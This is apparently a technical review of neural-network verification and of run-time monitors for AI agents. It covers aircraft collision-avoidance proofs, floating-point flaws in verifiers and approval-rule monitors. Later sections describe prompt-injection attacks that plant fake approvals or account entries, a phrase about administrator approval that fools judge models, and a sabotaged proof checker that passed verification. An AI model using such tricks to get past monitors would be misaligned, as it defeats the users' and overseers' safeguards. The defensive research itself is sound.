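| Vertical separation shrinking | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one random run in 88,000 was unsafe. With shrinking vertical separation, the rate was about one in 21 million, so most batches of 1.5 million runs would have contained no failures. Nearly all the failures in the random runs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. (Bak and Tran's text swaps the two, but their averages at equal altitude are 133 feet per second for the ownship and 998 for the intruder.) Someone who relied on these runs might have wrongly concluded that an ownship above 500 feet per second was safe.

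Simulations of this kind usually measure how much a system reduces the total number of near collisions. By that measure, a system can be worth having even if it causes some collisions, as long as it prevents many more. The measure is a sensible basis for deciding whether to install the system, but it doesn't support the claim that the system never steers one aircraft into another.

### A proof for very fast aircraft

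Since slow ownships caused so many failures, Bak and Tran tried proving safety for fast ones. They limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and succeeded in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second instead, they found another real counterexample, in which the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit.

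The proof covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, around the speed of sound. ACAS Xu is intended for unmanned aircraft, few of which fly that fast. The proof also applies only to the system that rounds its inputs, so engineers would have to deploy the rounding step with the networks. And it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

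They also proved, in about a minute, that the rounded system is safe at one lower pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. An earlier team had needed 227 hours of processor time to prove a simplified relative of the system safe at those speeds.

The counterexamples concern a neural-network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype, not the system in service. The experiments ran only the networks, not the original lookup table, through the encounters, so they don't show whether the compression introduced the fault or the table already had it.

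Katz and colleagues had proved guarantees about one component, but nobody had proved that those guarantees were enough to keep the aircraft apart, which the assume-guarantee rule also requires. A better network verifier could not have supplied that proof. Engineers usually have the opposite problem with networks that process camera images, because they can work out what the network would have to guarantee but can't prove that it does.

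### Perception contracts and TaxiNet

A perception contract states how accurate a camera-based estimate must be for the rest of the system to stay safe. The drone's condition on *e* is a small example. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land using cameras and compares these contracts to the weakest assumptions of Păsăreanu and colleagues.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. They first check the controller and the aircraft's motion on the assumption that perception is perfect, so that they can correct any faults there. They then compute the weakest assumption on the estimates.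 They consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy this assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely.

They propose checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving. But the assumption compares the estimates with the true position, which the aircraft doesn't know and uses a camera to estimate. They therefore use an assumption about the sequence of estimates alone. The controller's commands depend only on the estimates, so a monitor can calculate where a sequence of estimates would send the aircraft, whether or not they are correct. In a simple model of the taxiing aircraft, for instance, one right turn from a straight course leaves it heading right, and a second in a row takes it past the permitted 35 degrees, so the monitor must reject any estimates that would trigger both turns.

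This monitor needs a correct model of the aircraft's motion and starting position. It is stricter than one given the true position, because it must reject a sequence of estimates if any possible path that fits them is unsafe.

### How often TaxiNet is wrong

A second study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), replaces the guarantee with a probability. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. For example, the network got 4,748 of the 7,035 images of an aircraft heading straight right, so the model gives the network a probability of 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 of recognising a straight heading. These probabilities replace the camera and network, leaving a system small enough for a standard program to analyse in a fraction of a second.

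| True position or heading | Images | Recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Far left of the line | 398 | 25.4% |
| Left | 2,693 | 36.8% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% |
| Right | 3,304 | 65.8% |
| Far right | 629 | 35.6% |
| Heading left | 2,101 | 95.7% |
| Heading straight | 7,035 | 67.5% |
| Heading right | 1,972 | 51.6% |

The network is most accurate on the centre line, probably because its training images came mainly from there. On a taxiway, as with the drone, a mistake towards the centre is most dangerous at the edge. TaxiNet placed the aircraft on the centre line in 38 per cent of the images from the far left. It also mistook one side of the line for the other in eight images in the researchers' table, although they write that it does not do this.

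The claims to check are that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the line and never turns more than 35 degrees from it. Multiplying the probabilities in the published model gives about a 1 per cent chance that an aircraft that starts perfectly aligned has turned too far by its second steering decision. This rules out a "never" claim for this version of the system.

The researchers then added a run-time guard that checks each image against a set of rules about neuron values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. About 82 per cent of images passed. Among those, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.8 per cent for position and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. The chance of turning too far by the second decision fell to about 0.4 per cent.

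At that pass rate, ten failures in a row would occur about three times in 100 million if each image were an independent draw. But ten pictures taken in the same fog are likely to fail together. The error probabilities have the same weakness because, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state, they assume that the images are independent samples from conditions that don't change over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours, and these intervals don't account for a change in the weather.

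So the study gives a risk estimate for conditions like those in the images. Combining such estimates into a guarantee for a larger system is still difficult. In *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023) applied contracts to a whole aircraft taxiing system and listed what they found lacking, including a framework for probabilistic contracts, which would allow a component to occasionally fail to meet its guarantee.

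### Certificates for platoons and robot teams

In a platoon of cars, the components affect one another continuously. Suppose a car's spacing error after each step is half its present error, plus 0.6 times the error of the car ahead, plus a disturbance of 0.01 metres. Each car is stable on its own, since its error halves at each step when nothing disturbs it. But the error at which each car settles grows along the line, from 0.02 metres for the first car to 0.52 for the tenth and 3.73 for the twentieth.

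If the factor 0.6 becomes 0.4, the growth stops. Let *m* be the largest error in the platoon. After one step, no error can exceed 0.5*m* + 0.4*m* + 0.01 = 0.9*m* + 0.01. The largest error therefore settles at no more than 0.1 metres, however many cars there are.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, turn this argument into a certificate. Each vehicle *i* has a function *V*ᵢ, computed by a neural network, that measures how far it is from its desired state. A verifier checks that

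*V*ᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ(current state) + ψ|*d*ᵢ|,

where *j* runs over the vehicle itself and its neighbours, *d*ᵢ is the disturbance and ψ is a constant. For each vehicle, the factors γᵢⱼ must add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. The training program learns the factors together with the functions and rescales them so that they always meet this limit.

Each check involves only one vehicle and its neighbours, so a verifier such as α,β-CROWN never has to handle the whole platoon. The guarantees depend on one another, but the argument is not circular, because each guarantee about the next state relies only on the current states. For some regular structures, an engineer can also prove the certificate on a small system and reuse it on a larger one.

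The vehicles' true equations of motion are often unknown, so the method uses a neural network trained on data to approximate them. The researchers measure the largest error on a grid and add an allowance for what could happen between grid points:

error ≤ largest error on the grid + ½(*L* + *L*′)|Δ|

Here *L* is a bound on how fast the true system's output can change, *L*′ is the same bound for its approximation, and |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell. The certificate must hold with enough margin to cover this error. A program can calculate *L*′ from the network, but Zhou and colleagues assume that *L* is known from physics. If the true value of *L* is higher than they assume, the certificate may be false.

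Limiting spacing errors doesn't by itself prevent collisions. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, therefore add a barrier function *h*ᵢ for each robot or vehicle, with *h*ᵢ ≥ 0 marking its safe states. They require

*ḣ*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ,

where *j* again runs over the robot and its current neighbours, and μᵢⱼ is at least 0 for every neighbour. Suppose all the robots are safe and one of them reaches the edge of its safe set, so its own *h*ᵢ is 0. Its own term then drops out of the sum and the neighbours' terms can't be negative, so *h*ᵢ can't be falling. No robot can be the first to leave its safe set.

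A second function for each robot, similar to *V*ᵢ, shows that the robot eventually reaches its goal, so the combined certificate also covers liveness. The researchers tested the method in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons. The theorem applies only if every member satisfies its own condition. If the behaviour of one car's driver breaks that condition, the theorem no longer guarantees the safety of the other cars in the platoon.

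## Checking the verifier and the program that is deployed

The proofs about neural networks in the previous sections mostly treat a network as a formula over real numbers. The program that runs in the car or aircraft rounds nearly every result it computes, so it computes a slightly different function. The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding errors and bugs. It can therefore report that a property is proved when the property is false of the formula, or when it is true of the formula but false of the deployed program.

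### How the order of addition changes a sum

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not the whole number between them. Working from left to right, a computer that uses this format gets

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

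because the first addition rounds back down to 16,777,216. With the last two terms swapped, it gets

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format both orders give 1, and the same problem first appears at 2⁵³.

A single neuron may add up thousands of products. The formula doesn't specify the order, so the software uses one that suits the processor. A graphics processor splits the sum among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The order usually affects only the last few digits of the result, which matters only if the network's top two scores are almost tied. But a robustness proof covers every input in a region, including any for which those scores are almost tied.

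*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors can make a verifier's results wrong. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, on classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They produced pairs of images for which MIPVerify certified that no allowed change to the first image would alter the network's answer. The second image was within the allowed distance of the first, but the network gave a different answer for it when run in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. PyTorch can compute the same layer in several ways that round differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search for separate pairs for each one.

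The claim was only just provable for the first image in each pair. A margin can therefore protect an honestly trained network. Suppose a verifier proves that the top score always leads by at least 0.001, and someone proves that rounding never moves any score by more than 0.0004. Rounding can then shrink the lead by at most 0.0008, so the program gives the same answer as the formula.

A fixed margin doesn't help against an attacker who supplies the network, because the network can multiply a rounding error by a large weight. Jia and Rinard built networks that misled the bound-propagation method CROWN this way. They concluded that tuning a verifier's settings cannot fix the problem, and that verifiers must model the rounding accurately or allow for the worst case.

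### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, and distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let *f* be the network as a formula, with its output arranged so that a value of at least 0 means the property holds. Let *E* be the deployment environment, including the hardware, software, number format and possible orders of addition. Let *r*(*x*, *E*) be the set of all outputs the deployed program could return for input *x*.

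- A theoretically sound verifier reports "proved" only if *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in the region.
- A practically sound verifier reports "proved" only if *z* ≥ 0 for every *z* in *r*(*x*, *E*) and every *x* in the region that the computer can represent.

For the sum above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1 without rounding, so it reports 1 as both the lower and upper bound. These bounds are correct for the formula, but a program that adds in the first order returns 0. To cover every order, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that obvious candidates, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

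They then altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it detects its environment and gives wrong answers in some environments. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another version reacted to the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it received one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten. The images do not trigger the wrong answers, so searching for a suspicious input in an environment where the network behaves well would not find the fault.

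The researchers tested eight verifiers, including one in three configurations, on 100 test images for each altered network. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images.

| What the altered network reacts to | Configurations that failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 |

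The verifiers that failed included β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN, and the related GCP-CROWN. Four verifiers passed the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. The four may have used looser bounds or happened to add terms in a different order.

The hardest version misbehaved in none of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they still count it as a failure of the verifiers, because engineers can rarely say which orders a complex environment might use. The number-format result doesn't depend on this strict standard. An engineer could verify a network on a 64-bit workstation and install it on a 32-bit device, where nearly every answer would be wrong.

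An ordinary accuracy test on the device would expose this network at once. But the method can change the network's behaviour in any way, so an attacker could choose a subtler fault. Such a network is unlikely to arise without an attacker, so the attack matters mainly to people who verify networks they get from others.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 contest

Verifiers also make mistakes unrelated to deployment. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools in this year's contest lost points for results that the organisers counted as incorrect.

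| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on the sentence boxes of safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3-SAT puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Networks that generate road images |
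| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3-SAT puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine errors of very different seriousness. A false "proved" could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, but a missing or invalid counterexample may only mean that the tool found a real fault and recorded it badly. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't show how many of their errors were false proofs.

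A clean record is also limited evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for the extremes, and its author states that its "proved" verdicts are not sound. The contest still credited it with 204 proofs because no other tool produced a valid counterexample to them. Agreement between tools is not fully independent evidence when they share code. SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

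Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written by an AI system for a person who reads little of the code. The lack of incorrect results suggests that careful testing can make up for some of that missing review. But perhaps nobody fully understands the code that produced its 1,947 "proved" verdicts.

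### A stricter rule for counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only to within a small tolerance. Loosening the conditions in this way could introduce a counterexample to a claim that had none. One tool could then prove the original claim while another refuted the version with looser conditions, and both would count as correct.

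This year's rule allows no tolerance on the input and only a small one on the output. The organisers compute the output with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If it misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that reported "proved". Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but only if the output is this close to the limit.

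Such borderline cases remain because the organisers' own run also rounds numbers. If the claim is that an output never exceeds 1.5 and their run gives 1.50000001, the exact value could be on either side of 1.5. Specifying which software to use makes the verdict repeatable, but doesn't show the exact value or what another computer would return.

### Hidden counterexamples

Testing a verifier properly requires problems whose answers are known in advance. The contest's 3-SAT networks provide 50 true claims and 50 false ones. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides more realistic networks. Its 26 networks were trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, robust answers at most others, and they contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total. A verifier usually begins with a quick search for counterexamples, and if it finds one, it doesn't need its proof method. On these networks the search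 usually fails, so the proof method runs, and a faulty one may wrongly report "proved". The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The contest has adopted a version of this test as a benchmark. In 2025, every problem in the benchmark had a counterexample, so any "proved" verdict probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues noted. This year's version has 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. SuperSimple, which did well at finding counterexamples elsewhere in the main track, found none here. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 but also made its only error of the contest here. The penalty put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark, although it solved six more problems.

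ACT includes another test that takes less work and needs no special networks. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the verifier's bounds. If the bounds on a neuron's output are 0 and 2 and a sample gives 2.3, the verifier has a bug. The test finds a bug only if a sample's value falls outside the bounds, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

### Proofs that a small program can check

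A verifier can make a "proved" verdict as easy to check as a counterexample by writing out its proof for a separate program, called a proof checker. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to do this with a proof tree that splits the problem into cases, each of which ends in a contradiction.

The earlier claim was that *y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1) is at most 1.5 for every *x* between 0 and 2. The proof assumes that *y* is more than 1.5 and splits the range at *x* = 1. From 0 to 1, *y* = *x*, which is at most 1, and from 1 to 2, *y* = 1, so both cases contradict the assumption.

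The checker confirms that the cases cover every *x* and that the inequalities in each case contradict one another. It doesn't have to work out where to split or which inequalities to combine, so it mainly walks through the tree and adds multiples of columns of numbers. Its arithmetic is more stable because it needs no division. If rounding led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at one of the cases and the user gets a warning.

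The main drawback is the size of the proofs. A counterexample is always short, but a proof may need a huge number of cases. If a method gave a short proof of every true claim, then NP would equal coNP, meaning that "no" answers to problems in NP could always be confirmed as quickly as "yes" answers. Most computer scientists doubt this. To save memory and checking time, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by removing intermediate results that the verifier stored but the final proof doesn't use.

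Users must also trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that when a verifier produces proofs, the checker needs to be verified instead of the verifier. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Because a more reliable checker is usually slower, this one lets users choose faster, unverified data structures or accept parts of a proof without checking them, which means trusting Marabou for those parts.

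Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the contest. Such proofs would expose false verdicts about the formula. But a proof in real-number arithmetic would not rule out the networks that Szász and colleagues built, because the proof's claim about the formula can be true for those networks.

### One definition for the network and the proof

Even without rounding, the verified network may differ from the deployed one, and a valid proof about the first may then not hold for the second. Engineers usually write a network in PyTorch and then export it to another format, such as ONNX, for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the export can change what the network computes. Some export tools run the network once and record the operations it performs. If the program brightens dark images before classifying them and the recorded run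 used a bright image, the exported network lacks the brightening step. Other common errors concern the treatment of image borders, the order of the dimensions in a table of numbers, or settings that differ between training and use.

TorchLean avoids this translation by defining the network inside the proof assistant Lean. Running the network, calculating bounds and checking certificates all use the same definition. Lean can interpret that definition with exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so the user must specify which kind of arithmetic a theorem is about. External verifiers such as CROWN can still search for proofs, but Lean checks their certificates against the shared definition.

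Networks need fast routines for graphics processors to run at a practical speed. TorchLean can call these routines but does not verify them, and George and colleagues clearly label them as external. A theorem about the network in Lean therefore applies to the fast version only if the routines compute what they should. Developers also have to write their networks in TorchLean or import them, which brings back the translation problem.

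### Making the program match the proof

Integer sums, unlike floating-point sums, do not depend on the order of addition. A quantized network can use integer arithmetic because it stores its weights and signals as whole-number multiples of a small unit. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks as one way to avoid floating-point errors. Szász and colleagues see fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a route to practical soundness.

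Rounding the weights to whole-number multiples produces a new network, which may be less accurate and needs its own proof. Integers can also become too large for the computer's format. If a total wraps round to a negative number, the result is wrong in the same way whatever order the numbers are added in. The proof therefore has to show that no total exceeds the format's limit.

Engineers who keep floating-point numbers can keep the environment fixed instead. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation becomes practically sound if it follows the program's exact order of addition, number format and rounding rules. But the program can then no longer rearrange its sums for speed. Changing the library, the processor or the number of images processed at once may change the order and invalidate the proof.

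Compilation, the translation of source code into machine instructions, may not preserve the order of operations. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. To rule this out, someone has to verify the compiled program. Researchers have verified the compiled seL4 kernel, which has roughly ten thousand lines of code, for some processors. The software that runs a neural network on a graphics processor is far larger, and some of its source code is not public.

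Small systems allow a simpler check. An engineer who uses a Safety Net, the grid-based aircraft system described earlier, can run the compiled program on the flight computer at every grid point. If the computer always returns the same output for the same input, this test covers the rounding, the compiler and the libraries together.

### Bugs where verified code meets unverified code

Researchers who verify ordinary software learned some of these lessons earlier. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs in three multi-computer systems that their developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and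 the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example from a project in which AI agents build verified proof checkers for logic solvers. The proof covers how a checker reaches its decision, but not the short functions that print the decision. In a test of the safeguards, a deliberately altered checker called the wrong print function for each outcome. It still passed formal verification, and it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof.

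The project now records a digital fingerprint of all such unverified code, so any change to it can be detected. It also disregards evidence that an agent produces about its own work. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean start, reruns the tests and compares the compiled programs bit for bit. An exact match shows that the program came from the stated source code, but it can't reveal a bug in a compiler that both agents used.

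### What must still be trusted

An engineer who combines a checked proof, a shared definition of the network and a fixed environment still has to trust that:

- the specification states what people want, and every tool reads it in the same way. Until this year, the contest's format had no well-defined syntax, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted.
- the proof checker is correct, or the theorem prover that verified it is.
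- the unverified code that reads the files and prints the verdict works as intended.
- the cameras, sensors and preparatory software deliver numbers in the form that the proof assumes. A network verified for pixel values from 0 to 1 has no guarantee if it receives values from 0 to 255.
- the deployed system loads the same weights that the verifier examined.
- the compiler, the mathematical libraries and the routines for graphics processors compute what the proof assumes, in the assumed order.
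- the processor follows its arithmetic standard, and no memory fault changes a number.

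## Checking each action of a running system

Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, so an engineer who deploys an agent built on one needs another way to support a "never" claim. One option is a run-time monitor, a program that receives every action the agent proposes and decides whether to allow it. For a software agent, these actions are tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things such as send an email or move money. The safety claim then rests on the monitor, which can be small enough to verify, and on the assumption that no action bypasses it. The claim can hold even if the model is badly trained or under an attacker's influence.

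### Security automata

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run, and introduced the security automaton to write them down. The automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each action permitted in the current state. If the table has no entry for the current state and the proposed action, the monitor stops the program.

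A monitor can enforce only safety properties this way. Basin (2012) summarises the two conditions behind this result. First, a run's own sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether it complies, which excludes claims that compare two runs, such as confidentiality. Second, a run that complies must also have complied at every earlier point, because the monitor can't wait for a later action to correct a violation. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the theory to language-model agents, with rules about the whole sequence of tool calls and one SMT solver query per decision.

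Tool calls often have effects that nobody can undo, so the monitor has to decide before each one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks two things of such a monitor:

- It is sound if the executed actions never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is transparent if it changes nothing when everything the agent proposes complies.

A monitor that blocks every action is sound but not transparent. Ray proves that a monitor can have both properties exactly when the rule is a safety property and the monitor can compute whether the actions so far comply. These conditions are sufficient because the monitor can follow the automaton and block only the actions that would break the rule. A run can break a safety property only through such an action, so the monitor is sound. A compliant run contains no such action, so the monitor is also transparent.

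Another possible rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the monitor allows a payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. An older design, the edit automaton, holds the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases both. This fails if the agent needs the payment receipt to write the confirmation.

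Adding a deadline such as "within ten minutes" makes the rule a safety property but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rule is then broken by time passing, which a monitor can't block. For the same reason, a monitor can't make an agent finish its task by refusing actions.

### Keeping a safe action available

Ray's proof treats a blocked action as one that changes nothing. That is reasonable for sending an email, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second keeps moving when the monitor rejects a steering command, so the monitor needs a safe action to use instead. A monitor that replaces unsafe actions in this way is called a shield, and the program that supplies the replacements is the fallback controller.

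Suppose the car approaches a stationary lorry and needs 75 metres to stop. The shield checks the learned controller ten times a second, and the car covers 3 metres between checks. The controller keeps proposing to hold its speed.

- With a gap of 80 metres, the car will be 77 metres away at the next check and can still stop, so the shield allows the action.
- With a gap of 77 metres, the next check would come at 74 metres, which is too late. The shield brakes now, and the car stops 2 metres from the lorry.

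The shield checks whether the fallback could still keep the car safe after the proposed action. A control barrier function can do this check. The fallback needs a proof, but the learned controller doesn't, and the proof assumes that the real car can stop in 75 metres.

Software agents can get stuck too. If an agent cancels a flight in order to rebook it, and the monitor then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight. To avoid this, the monitor has to check that the rest of the plan is permissible before it allows the cancellation.

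### One payment rule, step by step

An automaton with one bit of memory can enforce a simple version of "no payment without prior approval" by recording whether the customer has approved anything yet. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which each approval applies to one exact action, including its amount and recipient, and the agent can use it only once. The table follows an invented agent through both versions.

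| Event | Unused approvals afterwards | Exact rule | One-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads an inbox with a £400 invoice from a supplier and a planted note that the customer has approved £900 to another account | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. The agent proposes £400 to the supplier | None | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3. The customer approves £400 to the supplier | £400 to the supplier | – | – |
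| 4. The agent proposes £900 to the other account | £400 to the supplier | Blocked | Allowed |
| 5. The agent proposes £400 to the supplier | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6. The bank's reply gets lost, and the agent proposes the same payment again | None | Blocked | Allowed |

The one-bit version follows the rule as worded but still allows the attacker's payment, because the customer had already approved something. The planted note doesn't affect either monitor, because both count only approvals that arrive through a channel the model can't write to. At event 5, the exact version deletes the approval before it sends the payment. If it waited for the bank's reply before deleting the approval, the duplicate at event 6 would pass.

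### Rules tested on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked five rules against recordings, without running any agent. The rules required prior approval for deleting things, removing protections, paying, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The recordings came mainly from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

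The rules flagged 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8 per cent) and 1,354 of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o (70.1 per cent). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). Two independently built monitoring engines, and a formally verified version of one of them, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so a bug in the engine is unlikely to explain the errors.

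The recordings are a more likely cause. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages, so the agent can't obtain an approval and the rules flag every risky action. In banking tasks, they caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. The study provides little evidence of how an approval rule performs in a product that does ask for approvals. The opposite error occurred in STAC, where one attack passed because the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" before it deleted something, and the rule counted the tool's name as an approval.

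Another rule allowed payments only to accounts that had already appeared in the customer's account data. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for the plain payment rule, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule by planting one line formatted like an account entry, and 94 per cent of the payments the rule had flagged now passed. They repaired the rule so that it accepted only data returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked against the repaired rule, though an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it. Both versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

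### Rules that need judgement

Ray gives the example of an assistant with three rules to show how much depends on what decides whether an action complies. The assistant may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in one day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal data to people outside an approved list. Code can check the first rule by keeping a daily total for each recipient, and the second by storing a single bit that records whether access has been revoked. For the third, another model usually has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and that model makes mistakes.

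Small error rates add up over a long run, as they do with an imperfect world model. If the judge misses 1 per cent of forbidden emails, independently of one another, an agent that attempts 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Ray tested 23 judge models on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack goals, and used a statistical method to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most a chosen share of attacks. At a limit of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything, but this was due more to the sample size than to the judges. Half of the attacks, at most 18, were used to set the threshold, and with that many the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, even for a judge that never misses. At a limit of 10 per cent, one of the better judges missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary instructions.

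Wording can also change a judge's verdict. Adding a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A check on a running total avoids this problem because the wording of an email can't change the total.

Many rules fall between these two kinds. Code can match a recorded approval to a payment, but a person or a model first has to turn a reply like "yes, go ahead, but not the second one" into that record. Sankar and colleagues leave this step out of their proof. In part of their experiments, a model did it, and some of the approvals it recorded were wrong.

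### Results with live agents

Sankar and colleagues' monitor, LeanGuard, allows a call only if four conditions hold:

allow ⇔ (some permission covers it) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (every check ran without error)

The last condition matters when data is missing. If the monitor can't find a customer's record, the test "this account is frozen" might come out false, and a rule that forbids payments from frozen accounts would then let the payment through. LeanGuard refuses the payment in this case. The researchers proved in the proof assistant Lean that the program's decision matches the logical meaning of the rules for every possible history.

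The LeanGuard monitor was tested on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, with five models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it they made none, as must be the case if the monitor works and no call bypasses it. One of the five models was also used to check the conversations for breaches of the written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of them without the monitor and 6.5 per cent with it, which is weaker evidence because that model was itself under test. Task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent when LeanGuard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9 per cent when it didn't.

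The table adds the results of deliberate attacks. Sankar and colleagues used the DTap benchmark and gave the agents read-only permissions. Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with each of two judge models as the monitor.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeed, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, all seven DTap areas | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
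| LeanGuard, telecom only | 55.1% → 2.4% | about 75% in both |
| Ray's strict judge, which blocked 78% of calls | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |
| Ray's lenient judge, which blocked 12% of calls | 4.7% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 24.3% |

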